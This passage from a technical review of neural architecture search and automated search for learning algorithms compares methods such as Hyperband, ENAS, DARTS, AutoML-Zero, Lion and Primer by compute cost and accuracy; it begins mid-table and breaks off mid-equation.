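| 150 | 93.61% | 0.71 | 93.95% | 0.37 |
| 300 | 93.69% | 0.63 | 94.05% | 0.27 |

Local search reached 93.61% after 50 tests. The next 50 tests added 0.24 points, but tests 151 to 300 added only 0.10. After 300 tests, local search had tested 0.07% of the space and achieved more than three quarters of the possible gain over the ResNet cell, while random search had achieved less than half.

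Ying and colleagues followed the curves much further, running each method 500 times for up to 115 simulated TPU-days, enough for about 5,000 architectures. Evolution and two methods that fit a statistical model to earlier scores overtook random search after about 25 architectures. They reached random search's final level in about a fifth of the time and kept improving. By chance, the final distance from the optimum still varied about tenfold between runs of the same method. Screening candidates with shorter training runs did not bring the expected speed-up. Among the top tenth of architectures, accuracy after 36 passes through the training data correlated only 0.365 with accuracy after 108.

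Random search improves very slowly after the first few hundred tests. With 2,000 tests, it averaged 93.64% accuracy in *Semi-Supervised Neural Architecture Search* (2020) and 93.66% in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). Both figures are slightly below the 300-test result in the table, so the set-ups probably differ and the results are not directly comparable. *Semi-Supervised Neural Architecture Search* ranks 93.64% 1,749th in the whole search space. If tests were exact, the best of 2,000 random architectures would rank about 210th on average. Noisy validation scores probably explain much of the difference in rank.

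Gaining the last few tenths of a point of accuracy takes the most tests. *Sample-Efficient Neural Architecture Search by Learning Action Space* (2019) compared several search methods that tested up to 40,000 architectures, almost a tenth of the space. The best method finished 0.011 points from the optimum and the next best 0.137, a difference of about 13 photographs in a test set of 10,000. (The paper labels these figures as test errors, but they must be distances from the optimum, since even the best architecture has an error of 5.68%.) According to *AlphaX* (2019), which used a subset of the same space, near-optimal architectures are all within 0.5 points of the best, so a search that finds one of them instead of the optimum loses little accuracy.

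Ying and colleagues count 12 architectures that they cannot reliably distinguish from the best. They estimate that a random draw finds one of these about once in 50,000 tries, so an even chance of success would take about 35,000 draws. But architectures within about six changes of each other tend to have similar accuracies, and 35% of the space lies within six changes of one of the 12. A search that builds on partial improvements can therefore often reach one of them.

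These curves may flatten early partly because the space is small and its designers made sure it included good human designs. Ying and colleagues compared two kinds of evolution and random search on a subset of 64,500 architectures and found the same ranking as on the full set, but both sets are far smaller than NASNet's space, where nobody knows the best architecture. When evolution and reinforcement learning levelled off at similar accuracies there, they may have been close to the best possible network, or both may have missed much better ones.

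## How was testing a candidate made a thousand times cheaper?

The NASNet search trained each of its 20,000 candidates for an average of 2.4 GPU-hours, recorded one accuracy figure for each and discarded the trained weights. From 2016 on, researchers found several ways to estimate accuracy with far less compute. They stopped weak candidates early, trained smaller versions of all candidates, predicted scores instead of measuring them, or made all candidates share one set of weights. Each method is a proxy and can rank candidates wrongly.

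### Stopping bad candidates early

Successive halving trains many candidates briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) keeps the best third each time instead, and its example starts with 81 candidates.

| Round | Candidates | Passes over the data for each | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
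| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The five rounds take 405 passes. Training all 81 candidates for 81 passes each would take 6,561, about 16 times as many. If survivors continue from their saved weights instead of starting again, the five rounds take 297 passes. With 405 passes, a random search could fully train only five candidates. If scores follow a bell curve and the early rounds never discard the best candidate, the winner of the 81 should be about 2.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for the best of five.

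The early rounds can discard good candidates that learn slowly. If two candidates would end with losses ν₁ and ν₂, comparing them is safe only once each loss is within (ν₂ − ν₁)/2 of its final value. Candidates that learn slowly or finish close together therefore need longer runs before the search can safely discard one, and nobody knows in advance how much longer.

Hyperband hedges against this by running several schedules. In the example, the five schedules start with 81 candidates trained for 1 pass each, 27 for 3 passes, 9 for 9, 6 for 27, and 5 trained fully. Together they take about five times the compute of a single schedule. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network for recognising digits, the schedule that started with 27 candidates did best. Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to pick that schedule in advance.

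Li and colleagues also tuned eight settings of a larger network on three image collections, where Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. Its best network for CIFAR-10 was not clearly better than published networks with the same architecture. It reached an error of 17.0% after a final, longer training run, compared with 18% for a human expert and 17.2% and 15.0% for other automated methods, although Li and colleagues could not reproduce the 15.0%.

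Early stopping suits this kind of tuning because many random settings are bad enough to fail quickly. Architectures in a well-designed search space perform much more similarly, which may be why shorter training was so poor at ranking the best tenth of NAS-Bench-101.

### Smaller training runs and predicted scores

Another option is to shrink the test for every candidate. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *EcoNAS*, measured what different kinds of shrinking do to the ranking. They trained 50 random networks fully on CIFAR-10 and again under 200 reduced settings, with fewer channels (narrower layers), smaller images, fewer training passes or less data. To compare the two rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation,

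ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of networks and d is the difference between a network's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

The reduced settings of the NASNet and AmoebaNet searches had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues recommend a setting that reached 0.85 with far less compute. This setting starts with 8 channels instead of 36, shrinks images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8, and trains for 60 passes instead of 600. Each pass takes roughly 1/256 of the usual computation. Narrower networks gave better rankings as well as faster tests, perhaps because they overfit less. For the same number of training steps, training on all the data for fewer passes worked better than training on part of it for more passes.

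The large searches could therefore have tested candidates better with less compute. But the 0.85 applies to random networks, and the best networks are harder to tell apart.

Zhou and colleagues then combined their setting with early stopping in an evolutionary search. New networks trained for 20 passes, the best of them for 20 more, and the best of those for another 20. The search took 8 GPU-days, about 1/400 of AmoebaNet's 3,150. Only about a factor of 20 came from faster tests, which took about 12 GPU-minutes per candidate instead of 3.8 GPU-hours, partly because the chips were newer. The other factor of 20 came from testing 1,000 candidates instead of 20,000.

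A performance predictor lets a search skip testing most candidates. The search tests some candidates, fits a statistical model that predicts scores from designs, and uses the model to choose which others to test. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, Progressive NAS, which works this way, matched the 3.41% error of NASNet-A without cutout in 225 GPU-days, about a ninth of what NASNet-A took.

### One set of weights for every candidate

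The largest savings in compute came from sharing weights among candidates instead of training each one separately. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called ENAS, which builds one large network containing every operation the search could choose at each position, such as convolutions of two sizes, two kinds of pooling, and an identity operation that passes its input on unchanged. A candidate is a path through this network. Each operation has separate weights at each position, shared by all candidates that use it there, so training one candidate partly trains many others.

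ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, it freezes the controller, the small network that proposes architectures, and makes one pass over the training images. For each batch, the controller samples an architecture, and gradient descent updates only the shared weights that architecture uses. In the second phase, ENAS freezes the shared weights and trains the controller by reinforcement learning, as Zoph and Le did. The reward is a candidate's accuracy on one batch of validation images, and measuring it takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run. At the end, the controller samples several architectures, and ENAS trains only the one with the best score from scratch.

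ENAS took 11.5 hours to search for a cell on a single GTX 1080Ti, a graphics card for gaming PCs, and none of its searches took more than 16 hours. Pham and colleagues put the NASNet search at 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, roughly 3,000 times as much. With cutout, the ENAS network had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, while a smaller NASNet-A had 2.65%. When ENAS designed a whole network instead of a cell, the error was 4.23%, lower than the 4.47% from Zoph and Le's search, but the ENAS network had three times as many weights.

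Sharing weights also creates a feedback loop. The controller samples architectures that score well more often, so their weights get more training, which raises their scores further. An architecture that does well early can stay ahead for this reason alone.

### Turning the choice into a mixture

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got rid of the controller. Instead of picking one operation for each connection, DARTS runs all of them and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions:

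ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₚ exp(αₚ)] · o(x)

Here x is the input, o is one of the possible operations, and αₒ is its strength. The sum over p makes the proportions add up to 1. With three operations of strengths 2, 1 and 0, the mixture is about 67% of the first, 24% of the second and 9% of the third. The strengths are ordinary numbers, so gradient descent can adjust them just as it adjusts weights.

In the inner loop of the search, DARTS fits the weights w to training images. In the outer loop, it looks for the strengths α that make the trained network do best on validation images:

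minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) = argmin over w of L_train(w, α)

Instead of a full training run for every small change in α, DARTS takes a single step,

w*(α) ≈ w − ξ ∇L_train(w, α)

where the gradient is with respect to w and ξ is the step size. It then alternates between one update of α and one of w. Because α also affects that single step, the exact gradient of this approximation includes a second derivative, which DARTS estimates with two extra forward and backward passes. Setting ξ to zero removes this work but gives worse networks, with an average error of 3.00% instead of 2.76%.

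The two loops need separate images. When Liu and colleagues adjusted α and w on the same images, the error rose to 3.56% in one version and 4.16% in another, probably because the architecture overfitted the training data.

One search took a day on one GPU. The usual figure of 4 GPU-days covers four searches with different random seeds. Choosing the best of the four took another GPU-day, and training the final network took 1.5, for a total of 6.5. Running every operation at once takes a lot of memory, so the search used a smaller network, with 8 cells and 16 initial channels instead of the final network's 20 and 36.

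At the end, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations and deletes the rest. In the example above, a third of the mixture disappears, and the search never tested the network that remains. Liu and colleagues list this mismatch as a weakness.

In some searches, DARTS fills its cells with skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged, and the final network performs badly. Part of the cause is probably the one-step approximation, which *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) also describes. The search adjusts the strengths to suit the shared network now, while its weights are still changing. A skip connection has no weights and works from the start, whereas a convolution becomes useful only after training. Skip connections also help gradients reach the early layers of the large mixed network. Neither advantage means that a finished network should consist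 mostly of skip connections. *Λ-DARTS* (2022) tries to prevent this failure by coordinating the choice of operations across cells.

### How well shared weights rank candidates

One-shot search avoids the feedback between choosing and training by finishing the training before choosing a candidate. Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*, trained a network containing every operation, switching off random parts of it for different groups of images, and then froze its weights. To test a candidate, they switched off every operation it lacked and measured the accuracy of the remaining network.

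When Bender and colleagues switched off too little of the network during training, it relied on all its parts working together, and most candidates got very low scores. When they switched off too much, it no longer concentrated on its most useful operations, and the scores bunched between 66% and 78%. They therefore started with almost everything switched on and gradually switched off more.

Testing 20,000 random candidates took about 80 hours on P100 chips, or 15 seconds each. Not counting the training of the shared network, each test used nearly 600 times less compute than one in the NASNet search, which ran on the same type of chip. By the earlier formula for proxies, the compute for 100 NASNet-style tests would be better used on shared-weight tests if their correlation with the longer test exceeded about 0.59.

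To check the ranking, Bender and colleagues grouped the candidates by their shared-weight score, drew four from each group and trained these separately for about 28 passes over the training data, averaging five runs for each. The two rankings agreed closely overall, but much less clearly among the top candidates. Candidates with shared-weight accuracies between 80% and 85% averaged 94.1% after separate training, compared with 94.4% for those at 90% or above. Drawing equally from every group also makes the agreement look stronger than it would among good candidates alone, and accuracy after 28 passes is only a proxy for accuracy after full training.

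Shared-weight scores also exaggerate the differences between candidates. Accuracies ranged from 30% to 90% with shared weights, but all the candidates reached between 92.0% and 94.5% when trained separately. Bender and colleagues explain that the shared network comes to depend on its most useful operations, so a candidate without them scores very poorly with the shared weights but learns to work without them when trained alone.

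The ranking was still useful. With 32 filters in the first layer, ten of the top candidates averaged 95.5% accuracy after full training, and ten random ones averaged 95.0%. The top candidates had about 1.6 times as many weights as the random ones, but small candidates with high scores reached 95.6% with fewer weights than the random ones. None of these networks matched NASNet-A's 96.6%, though Bender and colleagues had not optimised their search space for accuracy.

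All these methods still need to retrain the chosen architecture from scratch for the best results, as *GrowTAS* (2025) points out.

### Scores without any training

Some researchers skip even the shared network. They give a candidate random weights and score its response to a batch of examples. The score might measure how much its units' responses differ between images, or how strongly each weight affects the output. This takes seconds or less. *LiteTransformerSearch* (2022) used training-free search to find efficient language models.

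A training-free score has to do better than counting weights, which takes no compute and often works because larger networks tend to be more accurate. In Bender and colleagues' experiment, counting weights would have favoured the top candidates over the random ones but missed the small networks that did just as well. A training-free score also cannot measure how well a candidate learns over thousands of steps, so it is best suited to removing poor candidates before a more reliable test.

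### Starting from a trained language model

Most laboratories cannot train each candidate from scratch when the candidates are large language models. Recent searches therefore start from a trained model and replace parts of it. They usually replace attention, the part of each layer that lets a model use earlier text. Full attention compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The model must also store data about every token. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary, which is faster but loses detail.

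In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave every layer a choice between full and linear attention and froze the MLPs, the other large blocks in each layer. At each training step, the computer picked a random combination and trained it to imitate the original model. The search then looked for the few layers where full attention mattered most. After choosing those layers, the team compared different kinds of linear attention, designed a new one by hand and searched over its dimensions.

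Choosing the layers automatically raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 52.8% to 55.8%, and the average on mathematics from 26.5% to 31.2%. After all the steps, the scores were 58.1% and 34.9%, but some of the later gain came from the hand-designed attention.

Each version trained on 50 billion tokens, which takes about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about a fifth of the compute used in Primer's entire search. It is little compared with training a modern language model from scratch but a lot for testing one design. The search tested candidates at nearly full size, so Gu and colleagues did not need to rely on results from tiny models.

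The final model had two layers with full attention and two with attention limited to nearby text. With inputs of 64,000 tokens, it generated text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model of similar size, and 12 times as fast as the model it started from. It scored 60.8% on MMLU, compared with 60.3% for Qwen3 and 59.5% for the original. The improvement over the original may not come from the architecture, because the new model trained on another 400 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues also say their architectures may not be the best for training from scratch. *JetViT* (2026) uses the same approach for image models and, like the smaller Jet-Nemotron model, needs only two blocks of full attention.

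In *Super Apriel*, Ostapenko, Li and colleagues (2026) built a much larger shared network from a model with 15 billion weights. Each of its 48 layers offers full attention and three faster alternatives, which makes 4⁴⁸, or about 8 × 10²⁸, combinations. Testing one takes seconds, but there are too many to test them all, so they added a predictor. It gives each choice in each layer a number and adds these up to predict a combination's score. It can also add corrections for choices in nearby layers. Because the corrections involve only nearby layers, a computer can find within seconds the combination with the highest predicted score at every speed. The search tests promising combinations on the shared network and refits the predictor.

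Training the shared network took about 70,000 hours on H100 chips, or 2,900 GPU-days, which is more than the NASNet search used on much slower chips. But unlike NASNet's 20,000 discarded networks, the result is a usable model that can switch between combinations. The recommended fast versions generate text 2.9 times as fast as the full-attention version with 96% of its quality, or up to 10.7 times as fast with 77%.

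Rankings of 1,000 random combinations hardly changed during training, with a correlation above 0.98 between early and final versions of the shared network. This doesn't show that they match the rankings after separate training. Rankings were less stable among the best 5%, where a measure of agreement across training (1 means identical rankings) fell to 0.88, and to 0.77 in a smaller model with 0.5 billion weights. Ostapenko and colleagues warn that training only the early favourites can make them look best just because they get more training, the same feedback problem as in ENAS. In the 0.5-billion-weight model, continuing to train random combinations eventually gave even the favourites higher scores than training the favourites alone.

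Nvidia used a related method to cut a language model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). As in DARTS, gradient descent trains the choice of architecture alongside the weights, but Nvidia added a penalty that steers the model towards a target size.

### Did cheaper tests find better networks?

On CIFAR-10, the searches that used less compute found networks about as good as those found by the earlier searches. The figures below come from Liu et al. and Zhou et al. The CIFAR-10 networks were all trained with cutout or, for EcoNAS, with a recipe based on one that used it.

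| Search | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error | Weights | ImageNet error (small networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.65% | 3.3 million | 26.0% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.55% | 2.8 million | 26.0% |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 2.89% | 4.6 million | not reported |
| DARTS | 4 | 2.76% | 3.3 million | 26.7% |
| EcoNAS | 8 | 2.62% | 2.9 million | 25.2% |

The CIFAR-10 errors differ by at most 0.34 points, although the GPU-days differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Part of this small difference in error comes from the final training. When Liu and colleagues retrained NASNet-A's cell with their own recipe, its error was 2.83%, slightly worse than DARTS's. EcoNAS did better than NASNet-A on ImageNet, but a somewhat larger network from the AmoebaNet search had the lowest error in either comparison, 24.3%.

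The few attempts to use some of the saved compute for more searching did not lower the error, so compute per test was probably not what had held the earlier searches back. Pham and colleagues thought that ENAS trailed NASNet because they had not trained several finalists and picked the best. Liu and colleagues ran ENAS eight times and picked the winner by separate training, which took 4 GPU-days, and got an error of 2.91% instead of 2.89%. They also ran DARTS with a deeper network, closer to the final one. This doubled the compute, and the error rose from 2.76% to 2.88%, though they had to make the network narrower to fit it into memory. The limit probably lay in the search space or the test, as it probably did when evolution and reinforcement learning levelled off together.

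For language models, tests that needed less compute made otherwise impractical searches possible, and the clearest gains were in model speed. Training candidates to imitate an existing model tends to limit their quality to that of the original. Super Apriel's full-attention version averaged 74.2, almost the same as the original model's 73.9, and its recommended faster versions scored lower.

Weight sharing, which saved the most compute, works because different architectures can use the same trained weights. It doesn't work for optimizers, because testing an optimizer means seeing what weights it produces. A search for optimizers can still stop bad candidates early, use smaller models or predict scores, but it has to run some training for every candidate it tests.

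## What have searches over programs returned?

The obvious way to test more optimizers or learning algorithms is to make each training run tiny. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 search by Real and colleagues that started from empty programs, used runs so small that one CPU core could test 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second.

### Learning algorithms from 65 operations

An AutoML-Zero program works on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices. Its instructions come from a list of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine, multiplying a matrix by a vector or drawing a random number. Real and colleagues chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning, so the search must also find the code that calculates any gradients an algorithm needs.

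Most of the test tasks came from CIFAR-10. In each one, a random matrix shrank every image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, and the algorithm then learned to tell two of the ten classes apart.

Two shortcuts made the search faster still. Before fully testing a candidate, the computer runs it for ten training steps and ten validation steps and turns the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches a stored one, the search reuses the old score, which made the search about four times faster. The search also stops testing a candidate if its early accuracy is below the 75th percentile of the population's accuracies, which made the search another five times faster. Without the two shortcuts, a core would have tested only 100 to 500 candidates per second.

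### How rare good algorithms are

Real and colleagues measured the density of good algorithms by running a long random search on linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of eight inputs. They counted a program as good if its error was lower than that of a hand-written linear model trained by gradient descent. Only about one program in 10⁷ passed. For some tasks nearly as trivial, the density was as low as one in 10¹². A single core testing 10,000 programs per second would need 17 minutes on average to find a good program at the first density and three years at the second.

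Good algorithms must be much rarer than this in the full space, because the researchers restricted the space for this experiment. Programs could use only operations that a known solution needs, and they had the same length as that solution.

In runs of 10,000 candidates, evolution found good algorithms for linear regression about once in 200 runs, five times as often as random search. Its true advantage may be larger, because each run counted as at most one success. The advantage grew on harder tasks, and random search found no good algorithms for nonlinear data.

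Evolution still worked when Real and colleagues searched for programs that could reproduce labels generated by a small two-layer "teacher" network. When they scored programs on a single teacher, the winning program contained that teacher's weights. When they used 100 teachers, memorising one set of weights no longer worked, and the search found backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network. The researchers had again limited the operations to those that such a network needs.

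The main experiment removed most of these limits. Programs started empty, could grow and shrink, and could use 58 operations for predicting and learning. The team made 20 runs, each using 10,000 processes for five days, or 50,000 core-days. In 13 runs, the best program beat a two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used.

Real and colleagues then ran a final test of the best program on full-size images. It classified 84.06% correctly, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network and 77.65% for logistic regression, a simple linear method. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the older methods with as much compute as they had used to find and tune the new program. On three other image collections, the program beat the two-layer network by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

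A million core-days of searching produced a small practical improvement over a type of network that researchers had known for decades. The search space could not express convolutions.

### Accuracy with 10, 100 and 1,000 processes

Real and colleagues also repeated a simplified version of the search at three scales. They counted a run as successful if its best program beat a two-layer network's accuracy of 75.0%. The full method adds four improvements to basic evolution: detecting duplicates, hurdles, exchanging programs between processes, and extra tasks made from handwritten digits.

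| Processes | Runs of the full method | Successful runs | Average accuracy, full method | Average accuracy, basic evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 53% | 73.8% | 70.3% |

The search probably had a small chance of success with 10 processes, and that chance grew roughly in proportion to compute. If every group of 100 processes independently has a 10% chance of success, then 1,000 processes should succeed 65% of the time, which is within the margin of error of the measured 53%. Ten processes should succeed about 1% of the time, and at that rate 100 runs in a row would all fail about one time in three. The lack of any success with 10 processes could also mean that the search needs some minimum scale to work, but a steadily growing chance is a simpler explanation and fits the figures just as well.

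Increasing compute a hundredfold raised the average accuracy of basic evolution by only 0.3 points, and none of its runs succeeded at any scale. With the four improvements, the same increase added 3.3 points.

A separate set of 12-hour runs used 1, 10 and 100 processes. The full method reached average accuracies of 68.4%, 69.3% and 70.7%, while a version without duplicate detection, hurdles or digit tasks reached 67.1%, 68.1% and 69.1%. Together, these three additions raised accuracy about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The gains from each tenfold increase showed no sign of shrinking over this range.

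But several small runs could be better than one large run with the same total number of processes. With 10 processes, 23% of runs beat logistic regression, so at least one of ten separate runs would beat it about 93% of the time. A single run with 100 processes beat it only 59% of the time, perhaps because exchanging programs between its populations made them too similar.

### Lion

The search by Chen and colleagues produced the optimizer Lion. Their programs are given the gradient and combine 45 mathematical functions, so the search had less to discover than AutoML-Zero did. Good programs were still rare. The best of more than two million programs in a random search was clearly worse than AdamW on a small task, so the team filled the starting population with AdamW.

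One run used 100 TPU v2 chips for about 72 hours, or 300 chip-days. Final scores varied widely between runs, and progress levelled off after about 300,000 generated programs. The team therefore made five runs and started another round from the best program, which raised the score further. The total was about 3,000 chip-days, the equivalent of ten runs.

The evolutionary search clearly beat both a random search and a search that changed only the constants in AdamW, even though each of these controls used four times as much compute. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from tuning or luck alone.

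The larger problem was overfitting to the proxy task, as in the two runs described earlier. Of the 50 runs that Chen and colleagues examined, about half overfitted early. A long tail overfitted much later, and those runs produced programs that worked better on a much larger task. Making many runs was therefore more useful than extending one that had begun to overfit. If all 50 runs were full length, they took 15,000 chip-days, five times the total that the paper gives for the search.

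The team then selected programs in stages. Those with high proxy scores moved on to a task ten times as large, with a bigger model and more training steps. Only programs that beat the baseline there, and so had shown some ability to generalise, moved on to a task 100 times as large as the proxy.

After some tidying by hand, the chosen program became Lion. It keeps one running average m of past gradients g, and at each step it calculates

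θ ← θ − α · [sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λθ]

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where θ stands for the weights, α is the step size and λ controls a pull towards zero that AdamW also has. The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from that pull every weight moves by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which keeps two running averages.

The new optimizer is close to AdamW, the starting point of the search. AdamW divides the average gradient by the square root of an average of squared gradients, while the evolved program divides the average gradient by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the sign.

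Chen and colleagues report that the optimizer Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one type of image model by up to two points and cut the compute needed to train on a very large image collection by up to a factor of five. In their largest language-model runs, though, models trained with Lion had no better perplexity than those trained with the optimizer it replaced.

### Optimizer formulas and game-playing agents

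An earlier search for optimizers used far less compute. *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) adapted Zoph and Le's method by training a controller to write update formulas instead of architectures. The controller picks two inputs, such as the gradient or its running average, applies a function to each and combines the results, up to four times in a row. The search space held between 10⁶ and 10¹¹ formulas, depending on which inputs the researchers allowed.

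Each test first tried seven step sizes briefly, then trained a two-layer image network for five passes over the data. This took less than ten minutes, and the search typically finished within a day on 100 CPUs. The paper does not give the number of candidates, but 100 CPUs running ten-minute tests for a full day would complete about 14,000. The team retrained dozens of the best formulas for 300 passes on a larger network, stopping the weaker ones early.

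One of the winners, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by e ≈ 2.72 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and divides it by e when they do not. A variant raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small NASNet from 73.5% to 73.9%, and PowerSign itself slightly improved a translation system. On a language-modelling task, it did worse than Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. When Chen and colleagues later retested PowerSign on two newer image models, it trailed AdamW by 1.2 to 1.5 points. They blame the search space, because its formulas could use the running average but could not change how it is calculated, and Lion depends on such a change.

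The optimizer from *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also uses signs, which the paper presents as independent support for Lion's approach. Three searches with a similar result are some evidence for it, but Bello and colleagues had included the signs of the gradient and its average in their list of ingredients, so their search was likely to try them.

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) evolved loss functions for agents that learn by trial and error. They started from DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a network to predict Q, the total future reward after an action. DQN's loss is δ², where δ is the difference between Q and a better-informed estimate made one step later.

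The search ran on 300 CPUs for about 72 hours and evaluated around 20,000 programs, roughly one CPU-hour each. By the end, about 70% of new programs duplicated earlier ones, and 40% of the rest failed a quick first test, balancing a pole on a cart. About 18 of every 100 new programs went on to the full set of tasks.

One of the best loss functions adds a single term to DQN's:

L = δ² + 0.1Q

The extra term pushes the predictions down, which helps because DQN tends to overestimate rewards. Although the search had used only simple control tasks and small grid worlds, the new loss also worked on Atari games. On RoadRunner, it scored 65,516 points, compared with 39,544 for DQN. But Co-Reyes and colleagues report only four games, took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, and used the best snapshot from each of their training runs.

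### Primer's search

So and colleagues searched over architectures written as programs of basic operations rather than assembled from ready-made layers. In their search space, 78% of random programs the same length as the Transformer's broke down numerically within five minutes of training. Small trial searches from random programs made so little progress that the team started from the Transformer instead.

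The search aimed to find the best model after 24 hours of training on one chip. Training 25,000 candidates for that long would have taken 600,000 chip-hours. The team cut this by a factor of about 21. They trained each candidate for at most seven hours, by which time a Transformer comes within 10% of its final perplexity, and set four hurdles, each of which only the better half of the remaining candidates passed. The first hurdle came after about 14 minutes. A fifth hurdle would have meant judging models after less than ten minutes, when the scores were too noisy. Finally, the team retrained the best 100 candidates, which should have taken about 2,400 chip-hours if each ran for the full 24 hours.

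Primer reached the Transformer's quality with 1.7 to 4.2 times less compute, depending on the setting, and the savings were larger in longer training runs.

| Search | Compute | Candidates tested | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues (AutoML-Zero) | 50,000 core-days per run | not reported | empty programs |
| Bello and colleagues (PowerSign) | up to 100 CPU-days | not reported | untrained controller |
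| Co-Reyes and colleagues | 900 CPU-days | 20,000 | DQN |
| So and colleagues (Primer) | 1,146 TPU v2 days | 25,000 | Transformer |
| Chen and colleagues (Lion) | 3,000 TPU v2 days | 200,000 to 300,000 | AdamW |

The chips differ too much for an exact comparison, but the starting point clearly mattered. AutoML-Zero used most of its compute rediscovering what people already knew, while searches that began with a good existing algorithm could use all of theirs to improve it. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that starting from DQN instead of random programs raised the final score on the training tasks by 40%.

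### Flat stretches and jumps

A search over programs can run for a long time without improving its best score before the score suddenly jumps. One reason is that each mutation changes only one instruction, while a useful change may need several. In the searches by Chen and colleagues, about 70% of the instructions in late programs had no effect on the result. The team kept these instructions because a later mutation can connect them to the rest of the program and substantially change its behaviour. Until then, the programs change without affecting the score. Late in the search, about 89% of new programs behaved exactly like earlier ones. Recognising these duplicates took almost no compute, so a long flat stretch used less compute than the number of programs suggests.

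The other reason is that a few discoveries account for most of the gain. Real and colleagues removed six pieces of code from their best program, one at a time, and retuned the rest. Removing the piece that accumulates the weights from all training steps lowered accuracy by 4.11 points, more than twice the program's lead over the two-layer network. Removing any of three others lowered accuracy by 0.16 to 1.46 points, and removing either of the last two made no significant difference.

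Most of Primer's benefit similarly comes from two of its many changes: squaring the output of an activation function and adding a small convolution inside attention. On the original search task, a Transformer with only these two changes was 2.34 times as efficient as the standard one, while the complete Primer was 2.12 times as efficient.

Averages can hide such jumps. In Primer's search, the median score of the candidates rose steadily, and Co-Reyes and colleagues show learning curves averaged over ten searches.

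### Programs that suit the test

All these searches depended on tests that took little compute, and the winning programs often suited the conditions of those tests. Real and colleagues demonstrated this by starting from a working neural network and running 30 searches under each of several conditions. When training was short, all 30 runs produced a step size that shrinks over time, a well-known way to learn quickly, but only three did with ten times as many passes over the data. When training data were scarce, 8 of 30 runs added random noise inside the network, which helps to prevent overfitting, but none did with ten times as much data.

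This is useful when the test resembles the final task and harmful when it does not. Co-Reyes and colleagues searched from random programs using only the pole-balancing task and found a loss almost identical to DQN's, but without the discount that makes distant rewards count for less. When they added a second task, landing a spacecraft, the search found the complete formula. Both searches had reached the maximum score on their own tasks, so no one could tell from the scores that the first formula was incomplete.

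The optimizer in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* may have a similar weakness. It was tested in training runs of only 500 steps, and it averages squared gradients over roughly the last 16 steps. A common setting for AdamW averages over about 1,000 steps, but a 500-step run cannot show the value of averaging over that many. The paper recommends checking the result in longer training.

### What people still had to do

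The raw programs needed a lot of work before anyone could use them. Some of AutoML-Zero's programs used the length of a vector as the step size, and that length happened to be suitable on the small tasks. On full-size images it was wrong, and accuracy fell sharply. Real and colleagues had to read the code, find such lines and replace them with tunable constants.

Chen and colleagues removed redundant code from Lion automatically, then deleted three more functions by hand, two of them after checking that quality did not drop. They also merged two averaging steps, with factors of about 0.9 and 1.1, into one with a factor of 0.99. The exact constants in the evolved program, 0.899 and 1.109, give 0.997, so rounding shortened the averaging from about 330 steps to 100.

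So and colleagues tested Primer's changes one by one in two codebases. One change, which shared weights between two parts of attention, generally made models worse. Another multiplied some values by −1.12 and had no meaningful effect. A third, a much wider middle layer, helped small models a lot but larger ones less, so the team left it out of the version they recommend. The compute totals in the table exclude the researchers' time, and Chen and colleagues list the need for manual simplification as a limitation of their method.

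## Do learned update rules improve with more meta-training?

When the update rule is a neural network, it has no formula that people can read and trim, as they could with the code that became Lion and Primer. The search starts from one network, often with random weights, and adjusts it many thousands of times. More meta-training can mean more adjustments, a longer training run for each adjustment, or a wider range of tasks. There is much better evidence that widening the range of tasks helps than that training longer does.

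### Differentiating through a training run

Each adjustment needs a meta-gradient, which is the gradient of the trained model's loss L for the numbers φ in the update rule instead of the model's weights. Suppose the rule turns the model's weights θₜ into θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, φ). A small change in φ then changes the new weights at the rate

dθₜ₊₁/dφ = ∂U/∂φ + (∂U/∂θₜ) · (dθₜ/dφ)

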